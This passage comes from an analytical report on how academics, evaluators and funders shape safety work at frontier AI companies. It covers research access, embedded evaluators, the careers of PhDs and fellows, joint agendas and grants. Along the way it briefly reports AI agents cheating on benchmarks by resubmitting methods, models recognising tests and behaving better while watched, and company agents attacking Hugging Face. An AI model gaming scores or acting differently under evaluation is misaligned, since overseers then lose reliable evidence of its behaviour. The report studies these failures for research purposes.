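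But according to Strauss and colleagues, academic partnerships typically come with tightly restricted access, and the company must approve publication. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes similar problems across the technology industry. Researchers who collect public data with automated tools may hesitate to publish if they also need the company's API for other projects. Some data agreements exclude posts that broke a platform's rules, so academics who rely on this data will underestimate how much harmful material users see. A partnership is therefore more likely to help with a problem the company wants to solve than with one it would rather not publicize.

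### How academics and company staff see each other

Two interview studies from 2026 suggest that mutual distrust also limits collaboration. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI will soon automate AI research and what might follow. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously done so, and nine were at universities. The others worked at nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

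Everyone at a frontier developer said that colleagues regularly discussed this possibility and that their leaders encouraged these discussions. Academics had often given it little thought, and some considered it professionally risky to discuss. One said researchers who raised the subject could be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some company researchers thought academics were out of touch because they had not watched the technology improve from inside a company. Sceptics replied that companies have reasons to exaggerate because they want to impress investors.

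A company researcher who holds this view of academics may not bother to read their papers. An academic who thinks the companies are exaggerating may avoid studying the risks that most worry company staff. However, Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may hold stronger opinions than those who did not. The team found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The study therefore shows that some prominent researchers hold these attitudes, but not how common the attitudes are.

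Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. About 71% of those surveyed worked in academia, and only one interviewee worked in industry, so the study mostly reflects outsiders' views of companies. Several interviewees doubted that company research was neutral. A manager at a nonprofit said that companies have business reasons to make their models look robust, and found it very problematic that people trust company results because the companies employ the best scientists. One student saw prejudice against traditional academia among AI safety researchers who think it has produced little good work.

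Technical researchers collaborated with other fields less often than social scientists or governance researchers did, and rated studies of human users as less useful than social scientists did. If the same attitudes prevail in companies, they are less likely to use research from other fields, because the staff who decide how to train a model are mostly technical.

Distrust may matter more if companies stop releasing their best models. Field and colleagues asked whether developers would sell models capable of speeding up AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected developers to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Outsiders could test an internal model only if the company gave them access.

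### What each level of access allows

Researcher access is the permission and technical means to study a company's models or data. The level of access strongly affects what researchers can discover.

| Level of access | What a researcher can do | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Ask questions and read the answers | The exact model version and the filters around it |
| API | Send thousands of automated queries and sometimes retrain the model on new examples | The weights, the training data and the model's internal activity |
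| Published weights | Inspect and alter the model's internal activity | Most of the training data, and how people use the model |
| Inside the company | Examine unreleased models, training runs and monitoring records, and question staff | Whatever the company excludes |

Research on emergent misalignment shows how access to a model affects what researchers can study. Betley's team could discover the effect by retraining GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. Finding the "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o required OpenAI's internal access to the model, but researchers at Bonn could look for similar features in models with published weights.

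Researchers can have a model's weights and still know nothing about how people use it. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give access to some of their usage records in stages. Verified academics would get limited samples with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand any of the records. Sharing records might give evidence to people who want to sue the company, so the proposal includes some protection from liability.

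### Legal protection for outside testers

Researchers who test a model without the developer's cooperation risk losing their accounts or being threatened with a lawsuit. Most developers' terms of service forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, which safety testing often requires.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and a large group of co-authors proposed a "safe harbour" for researchers who test AI models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Companies would promise not to take legal action against them. Companies would also promise not to suspend their accounts, or at least to let an independent body review each suspension. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support.

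The results so far look modest. The proposal does not appear to have led to a shared commitment from developers, and Strauss and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours in 2025. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a related request for an exemption that would have let researchers bypass technical protections to study harmful outputs of generative AI, reasoning that the copyright rule was not their main obstacle. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's new indicator on good-faith testers gives companies a small reputational reason to adopt a safe harbour.

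Even a perfect safe harbour would protect only research on models that outsiders can already access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its systems. Researchers could not have learned about incidents inside the company by testing its models through an API.

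### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies' actions since then have differed considerably.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since December 2025, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

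Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is more convincing. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover.

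This is the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. The nonprofit SecureBio started at this level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may challenge. The right to publish was hard to win. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could say because they feared that trade secrets would leak.

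By October OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. They included Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 joint paper on keeping models' reasoning readable. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that both believed they had been dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but evaluators learn little from employees who fear that talking to them could end their careers.

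On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. According to ITPro, the assessors can get access to unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, depending on what each project needs.

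That is much more access than an API offers, but less than an employee gets. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carried the report, adds that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

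In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which is much easier to satisfy, and did not mention the September pledge.

Both companies still choose their evaluators and can end the arrangement. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that nobody has settled who will pay for such work in the long run. Evaluators paid by developers may soften their reports to keep the contract, while those paid by donors depend on the few donors who already fund most of the field.

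None of the six organisations the two companies have named is a university. Embedded work suits nonprofits and firms that can assign staff full time and accept secrecy, while academics have to teach and their students have to publish. Universities could still give researchers leave to do this work, or help develop the methods evaluators use. Otherwise, academics must rely on the published reports and on evaluators being free to say what they were not allowed to see.

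## Career data on researchers who move into companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have not named a university as an embedded evaluator, but universities trained many of their researchers. Training them could be the largest influence academics have on frontier AI. For it to make models safer, students who learn to take a risk seriously have to join a frontier developer, work on safety there, and change what the company does. A new PhD who takes a job at Google has met only the first condition.

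### Where new PhDs go

MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson about industry's growing hold on computing power, data and skilled researchers. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies' hiring of AI faculty also rose roughly eightfold from 2006.

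Stanford HAI has newer figures from the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

The shares leave out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else. With them included, industry's share in 2024 was about 63%. In the data, industry's share fell by 12 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, although Stanford HAI's summary describes it as flat. The number of graduates going into industry was nearly flat, rising by 8, while the number going into academia rose by 66.

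Companies still hire about two in three new AI PhDs, although universities are keeping more of them than before. Governments can also affect the supply of graduates. In 2024, 55% of new PhDs in AI software fields in the United States were not US residents, and Stanford HAI expects the number of foreign graduates to fall because the federal government has revoked student visas.

The survey covers all kinds of AI specialists and companies, so a graduate who improves a retailer's product recommendations counts the same as one who tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. It shows that universities supply industry with AI researchers, but not how many of them go to frontier developers or care about safety.

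### What the training programmes report

Programmes that train safety researchers publish more relevant figures. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, the mentoring programme MATS reported 446 fellows over four years. It said about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded safety start-ups. In a later notice, MATS put the number of fellows above 500 and specified that the 80% refers only to people who finished before 2025.

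That figure combines nonprofits, companies and government institutes, so it does not show how many alumni work for frontier developers. Some alumni influence the developers from outside. Apollo Research, which MATS lists among its alumni's start-ups, is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors.

*Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of alumni survey responses, found that the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations ranged from 50% to more than 80% across cohorts. It warns of a strong bias towards alumni who are still engaged with the field, because they are more likely to answer. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills add to the supply of capable safety researchers, but a better résumé or reference may only help one candidate get a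 job that another would have done equally well.

Anthropic runs its own four-month fellowship programme. According to Anthropic, more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on safety at the company. Anthropic had earlier reported that over 80% of the first cohort had produced papers and over 40% had joined the company. The later rates may be lower because the programme grew, or because recent fellows have not finished their papers.

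The programme is a weaker example of university influence than it first appears, because applicants do not need a PhD or machine learning experience, and Anthropic's staff propose the projects that fellows choose from. The company is largely training people for its own research agenda.

MATS and Anthropic collected these figures themselves and published them to attract applicants. Even if accurate, the figures don't show what the fellows would have done without the programmes, since people who apply to a safety programme already want to work on safety. MATS could find out by comparing the careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place with those of applicants who narrowly got one.

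### Whether they keep working on safety

Frontier developers do not appear to publish how many of their safety staff stay, switch to making models more capable, or leave. The MATS figure is somewhat reassuring because it covers people who finished the programme at least a year before the notice. But someone who had left a developer for a nonprofit would still count as a success.

Outsiders would find it hard to collect the missing data. Many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have the title "Member of Technical Staff", which does not show whether they work on safety. The same work can also advance both safety and capabilities, as training on human feedback did.

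The best-known departures were those of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in the same week in May 2024. They had led a team that studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. When OpenAI announced the project in 2023, it promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The company broke up the team after the two resigned. Leike wrote that safety had come second to new products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic to continue similar work.

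When a researcher moves like this, one company loses a safety expert but the field does not. But over time, such moves could concentrate safety researchers at the companies that already take safety most seriously. The companies that most need persuading would then have the fewest employees who could understand outside research or argue for using it.

Employees who leave in protest do not always explain why. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. The following month, The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, had signed a letter asking AI companies to renounce such agreements and support open criticism. OpenAI had already dropped its agreements after a public outcry, partly because former employees had spoken to the press.

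Some staff leave involuntarily. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI lost two researchers who had led a well-known safety paper when it dismissed Balesni and Korbak. Staff also move into safety work. In November 2026, Anthropic reassigned more than 100 employees from capabilities to safety. Nobody outside the companies can say whether more people leave safety work or move into it.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

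The largest public act by company staff so far was the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. It warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, the letter asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let them slow down together. It did not call for a pause, as The Decoder points out.

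*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories from that day, names 1,134 people, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among them. The list also includes recruiters and sales staff, so it can't be used as a count of worried researchers. By September the number of signatories had passed 1,300.

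thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The estimate takes staff numbers from LinkedIn. The figure for DeepMind is probably too high, because it counts signatories from anywhere in Google. Even so, the difference between Anthropic and the others fits the concern that safety-minded people gather at one company. xAI was conspicuously missing.

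OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but their leaders seem not to have needed employees to persuade them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that he had already discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Fortune (2026) lists several of Anthropic's co-founders among the signatories. The letter also asked for government action and required nothing of the companies.

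It may still have had some effect. More than three-quarters of the first signatories gave their names, so they evidently did not expect to be punished for signing. An executive who later proposed a slower pace also knew that many employees would support the idea. Amodei made such a proposal six weeks later, although he gave other reasons for changing his mind.

Other decisions went against what safety-minded staff might have wanted. In February 2026, Anthropic, where the largest share of employees would sign the letter that July, dropped its pledge to pause. Both companies paused some of their training after the summer's security incidents, but Fortune (2026) reported in September that they were also said to be working on more powerful models. The article covered the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the letter and who accused AI companies of gambling with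 people's lives.

A resignation like Coxon's suggests that at least one employee thought persuasion was failing. It cannot show that persuasion fails in general, because employees who persuade their leaders have no reason to resign, and the press rarely reports their successes. Stronger evidence of staff influence would be a decision about training or release that leaders announced and then reversed because employees objected. The record of the letter contains nothing close to this.

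The evidence is better for technical changes. Anthropic says that one fellow developed a method that can block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, after seeing only a handful of examples. It calls this a key component of its ASL3 safeguards, the stricter protections it introduced for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also used inoculation prompting in Claude's training after a team in the fellowship programme worked on it. Both accounts come from Anthropic, but they describe specific methods that someone inside the company built or tested. On this evidence, new staff can more easily improve how a company carries out a decision than change the decision itself.

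### What universities lose and gain

Companies that hire professors take teachers away from universities. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin recorded AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, then compared the AI start-ups that students from affected and unaffected universities later founded. Students from universities that lost professors founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. The effect was significant for the departures of tenured professors, professors at top universities and specialists in deep learning, the method behind today's AI models.

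Gofman and Jin concluded that local economic shocks were unlikely to explain the pattern. They thought the best explanation was that students had learned less about AI. Their evidence concerns start-ups, but the same loss would presumably affect students who might have become safety researchers. If a company hires the only professor in a department who teaches the subject, it gains an expert now but reduces the number the field will have later.

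Research can also benefit when academics work with companies. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023), presented at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, found that papers at leading AI conferences received an average of 115 citations if they had a corporate author or affiliation and 38 if they did not. Most of this gap arose because companies attract stronger researchers. To separate the effect of the company from the quality of the researcher, Yue identified 3,965 people who worked at a university and a company at the same time, and compared the papers each wrote with their university team and with their company team. Company involvement raised citations by between 12% and 44%, depending on the statistical model, and made a paper 54% more likely to be among the most cited 5%.

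Yue explains this as a trade-off. Companies provide computing power, data and engineers, but steer researchers towards projects that serve the business. Science gains when the best project for the company is also good for science. One example is distillation, a way to make a small model imitate a large one. Researchers at Cornell developed the idea, and almost a decade later Geoffrey Hinton, who had moved from the University of Toronto to Google, used Google's data and computers to extend it to neural networks. Google wanted models small enough for phones, and Hinton's paper became one of the most influential in AI.

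Consistent with this account, the benefit was larger at companies with more resources, and the same researchers shifted towards computer science and language processing and away from problems in medicine, biochemistry and physics. However, comparing each person with themselves does not remove every bias. Researchers may take their most promising ideas to the company because it has the resources to pursue them, which would make the company's effect look larger than it is.

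Yue's result suggests that a move to a company will help most with safety problems the company already wants to solve, such as making a model follow instructions, and least with the neglected topics that Delaney and colleagues identified. Joint appointments look better than outright departures, because the university keeps a teacher who can also work on topics that don't interest the company.

### The dispute over joining a frontier developer

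People who want to reduce the risks of AI disagree about whether to work for the companies that develop it. Supporters of joining say some jobs, such as testing models before release or protecting them from theft, directly reduce risk and are hard to fill. Staff also have access to unreleased models and to the people who decide how to use them. A cautious developer may also set an example for others. After Anthropic adopted its safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones.

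Opponents reply that most jobs at a frontier developer make its models more capable or its business more successful, which leaves everyone less time to make AI safe. Even safety research can have this effect if it produces a better product. Employees also absorb their colleagues' views, and shares in the company give them a reason to stay and keep quiet. A cautious company can also start to set a different example, as Anthropic did when it gave up its pledge to pause.

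The two sides are far apart. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, called the July letter decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He wrote that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed about it as they do about whether AI will destroy civilisation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who signed the letter, thought that a change of pace might be needed and would take preparation, which he sees as useful even if nobody yet knows whether a slowdown will be necessary. Soares considers people who keep building while they prepare part of the problem.

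People also disagree about whether one person's choice of job matters. If a company can easily replace a recruit, that person does little extra harm by taking a harmful job and little extra good by taking a safety job. But companies pay researchers very high salaries, which suggests that the next candidate is often noticeably worse and that a good recruit therefore makes a difference in either kind of job.

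Access is a stronger reason to join a company for putting research into use than for doing research. Even the developers' own safety papers rarely needed a frontier model, so outsiders could have done most of that research. But an outsider cannot add a safeguard to Claude or stop a release. The case for joining is therefore strongest for jobs with direct responsibility for tests and safeguards, and weakest for general research jobs taken in the hope of changing the company's culture.

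### When AI systems propose the safety methods

The value of trained people also depends on what AI can do without them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared safety methods from AI agents with ideas from 28 human researchers. Chen did the work as an Anthropic fellow, Wen is at Berkeley and Kirchner is at Anthropic.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct ten known faults in small, openly available models, among them deception, sycophancy and made-up facts. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and tried again. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

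share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that answered 60% of questions honestly before training and 80% afterwards had closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the test results for each fault using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Closing 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives 20%, and a method that brings no improvement on one of the tests gets zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

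The human researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen's team then implemented. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's other abilities intact. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

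Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents could learn from each attempt, while the humans had to submit an idea without testing it. The best AI result was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it was probably partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by 2 points, the top one would appear about 5 points better than it was. Researchers at frontier developers, with more time and computing power, might also have produced stronger ideas than the 28 did.

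The cost difference is harder to dismiss. The team paid its human researchers $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for eight hours. Five agents at about $4 an hour each would cost about $130 over 6.4 hours, not counting the processors used for training. University groups could afford such agents, at least for small models.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released model, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The audit covered the same ten faults, so the result does not show that an agent can replace the rest of that training.

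All of this depended on people having already identified the faults and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to improve against when a fault is new or too rare to have a test. Emergent misalignment was such a fault until Betley's team noticed it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that on tasks where nobody can easily check the answer, automated research may contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, which could leave a company confident that an unsafe model is safe. Even on the well-measured tasks in Chen's study, monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

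Universities that want their graduates to remain useful to developers should therefore teach them to discover new faults, design tests and find errors in research that looks convincing. Skill at inventing fixes for known faults is likely to lose value first. Automation could also make hiring a weaker route to influence, since companies listen to safety researchers partly because they are hard to replace. If AI agents can do more of a safety team's work, a threat to resign will worry the company less.

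## Joint research agendas and international scientific reports

AI agents can improve fixes for known faults, but people still have to decide which problems to study. Scientists from competing companies and countries have tried to decide together by writing joint research agendas and international reports that review the evidence.

An agenda gives funders who are not AI specialists a list of projects worth funding. A scientist inside a company can cite it to support a proposal, which a manager may take more seriously if rival companies' scientists also consider the problem urgent. It can also create a shared vocabulary, so that two companies reporting on "control" mean the same thing. If agendas have these effects, there should be grants for the listed projects, company proposals approved because employees cited an agenda, and system cards that use its terms.

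### How scientists wrote the Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) began at a conference on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It combines the first International AI Safety Report with about a dozen existing agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The text then went through several rounds of comments and revision to capture points of broad agreement.

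The 2025 edition divided safety research into three areas. Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers ways to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and verify the result. Control covers ways to monitor a system in use and intervene when it misbehaves.

Participants met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the second edition came out in July. Its lead writers were Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Nobody from xAI was listed. Contributors took part as individuals, so their employers have not endorsed the text.

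*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) added societal resilience as a fourth research area. It covers ways to limit the damage when prevention fails, such as patching software faster, sharing incident reports and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The 2025 edition had treated resilience as part of control. It became a separate area because misuse and malfunctions had increased, and because models with published weights, whose safeguards anyone can strip, were only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Resilience research is also well suited to periods when AI developers are reluctant to act, because companies that sell DNA, for example, can screen their orders without any AI developer's consent.

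A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. Three concern design: least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), traceable identity and auditability. Three concern testing and deployment: validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability. The other four apply while the agent is running: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. The report warns that some principles are backed by much less evidence and fewer tools than others, and that systems of many agents are still a subject of basic research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the month the report came out. The attack came too soon to test whether companies would follow the principles, but it supports the warning about systems of many agents.

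So far there is little sign of a shared vocabulary. Officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which helped organise the process, claimed in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that the 2025 edition provided a common language for international collaboration. The 2026 edition has a glossary, which distinguishes, for example, validation (checking that the right system was built) from verification (checking that it was built correctly). But a note limits the definitions to that document. The Consensus also uses "control" to cover monitoring and intervention for any AI system, while many safety researchers use it only for methods that would contain a model even if it were working against its developer.

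### From a priority to a project

One of the 2026 priorities is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests will look safer than it is. Casper and Mindermann cite the nonprofit Apollo Research, which found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often wrote in its reasoning that it was in a test. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Casper and Mindermann suggest removing the cues that reveal a test, but leave the design of the experiments to others.

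A university group could begin with an existing safety test and rewrite every task to look like ordinary work, with realistic file names and no hint of an examiner. It would run both versions 10,000 times and search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. If a is the rate of misbehaviour when the model recognises the test, u is the rate when it does not, and p is the share of runs in which it does, then:

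observed misbehaviour = p · a + (1 − p) · u

Suppose the model recognises the original test in 40% of runs and misbehaves in 3% of all runs, but recognises the rewritten test in only 10% and misbehaves in 4.5%. These figures imply that the model never misbehaves when it recognises the test and misbehaves in 5% of runs when it doesn't. The original test therefore understated the second rate by two-fifths. The calculation assumes that rewriting the tasks changed nothing else, and that the model always mentions a test when it notices one. The second assumption is doubtful, so the group would also need a way to detect awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

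The group could do this with a model whose weights and reasoning are public. To repeat it on Claude, the group would need Anthropic to release the model's full reasoning. A funder can learn from an agenda that the project is worth paying for, but the researchers still have to obtain the money and access.

Some existing work fits the agenda without clearly coming from it. Singapore AISI's web page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also presents a joint test by the Singaporean and South Korean safety institutes. The institutes gave AI agents 12 realistic office and customer service tasks and found that an agent could complete a task while mishandling private data. The test fits the Consensus's call for tests that reflect how reliable agents are in real use, and staff of the Korean institute contributed to the 2026 edition. But Singapore AISI does not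 say that the Consensus prompted the test, and two government AI safety bodies could easily have thought of it themselves.

### Methods that companies already have

Casper and Mindermann write that many recent incidents "have been preventable with existing methods", and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. A research agenda can only partly solve this problem, because a grant to invent a new safeguard may achieve nothing if a developer does not use the one it already has.

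The problem is clearest with sexual abuse images. Researchers already have filters that remove such material from training data, tools that detect it and watermarks that identify generated images. The paper concludes that the main obstacle is getting companies to standardise and adopt these tools. It makes a similar point about outside audits. Secure ways to let an auditor examine a model without being able to steal it are known to be possible, but companies have not built all the tools they could. More research is clearly needed on biological weapons risks, however, because nobody has a reliable way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model with published weights so that later training cannot restore it.

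The paper does not count the preventable incidents, so "many" could mean a small minority or nearly all of them. Researchers could find out by asking independent reviewers, for every entry in an incident database, whether a method published beforehand would have prevented it. If most incidents were preventable, funders could do more good by funding research into why companies leave safeguards unused. OpenAI's unreleased text watermark suggests that fear of losing customers is one reason.

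The Consensus excludes policy research, although its writers believe that incentives are a large part of the problem. This probably made agreement easier, since American and Chinese scientists can agree more readily on how to test a model than on how to regulate the company that made it. However, a funder who relied only on this list would neglect research on adoption.

### The International AI Safety Report

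Governments at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report to provide a common account of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the first edition appeared in January 2025. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote it, with guidance from over 100 experts.

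More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel that commented on drafts. The published list includes China, India and the European Union but not the United States. Eighteen companies also reviewed the text, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers kept full discretion over the content.

The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Governments with opposing policies can therefore support the report, but they can also praise it and do nothing. Haas expected experts to influence states partly through a shared policy aim, which the report gives up to gain wider acceptance.

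Other scientists are the report's best-documented users. The first Singapore Consensus drew on it heavily, and the second adopted its structure. Examples of a government or company changing a decision because of the report are much harder to find. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety policies in 2025, but most of the companies with such policies had promised them in Seoul eight months before the first edition came out. Better evidence of influence would be a law that adopted one of the report's definitions, or a developer that added a test after the report identified a gap in its testing.

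### Where the money went

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total later rose to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, charities and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes.

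The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. The UK government announced the grants in February 2026 and said the projects were in eight countries. The grants average about £450,000, a large sum for a university group. Some recipients also get computing power and advice from the institute's staff.

Several of the projects are unlikely to have come from a developer. Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives and limits on memory could keep an AI system under control. Physicists and computer scientists at Stanford are testing a training method with more predictable results than the usual methods.

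It is too early to judge the results, because the announcements describe plans and most of the work began in 2026. The fund's future is also uncertain. In February the institute promised a second round that summer. But a later notice, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, said that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

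The Singapore Consensus may have helped to justify the fund, which opened three months after the first conference. But the Consensus used the institute's own agenda as a source, so any overlap between the grants and the Consensus could mean that the institute influenced the Consensus. The same is true of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agendas were also sources. To show that the Consensus changed funding, a researcher would have to find a priority that came only from academics, then compare how much each funder spent on it before and after April 2025.

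The companies' own fund is smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, reported in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that 11 organisations, chosen from more than 100 applicants, had received a total of over $5 million. Recipients included Caltech and the universities of Toronto and Illinois. The fund's original manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum took over the fund and decided to spend the remaining money on narrower, urgent problems.

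Three of the 11 recipients, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty, are now outside evaluators for OpenAI or Anthropic. Grants like these may help strengthen organisations that can test frontier models, which is a more concrete result than most agendas produce. However, Apollo tested o1 for OpenAI before the model's release in September 2024, which was before this round of grants, and the developers might have chosen the other two anyway. Through the grants, developers have also helped pay for research by organisations that now assess them.

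The two funds together had only a fraction of what a developer spent on computing for a single frontier model in 2025.

### The request for a third of research budgets

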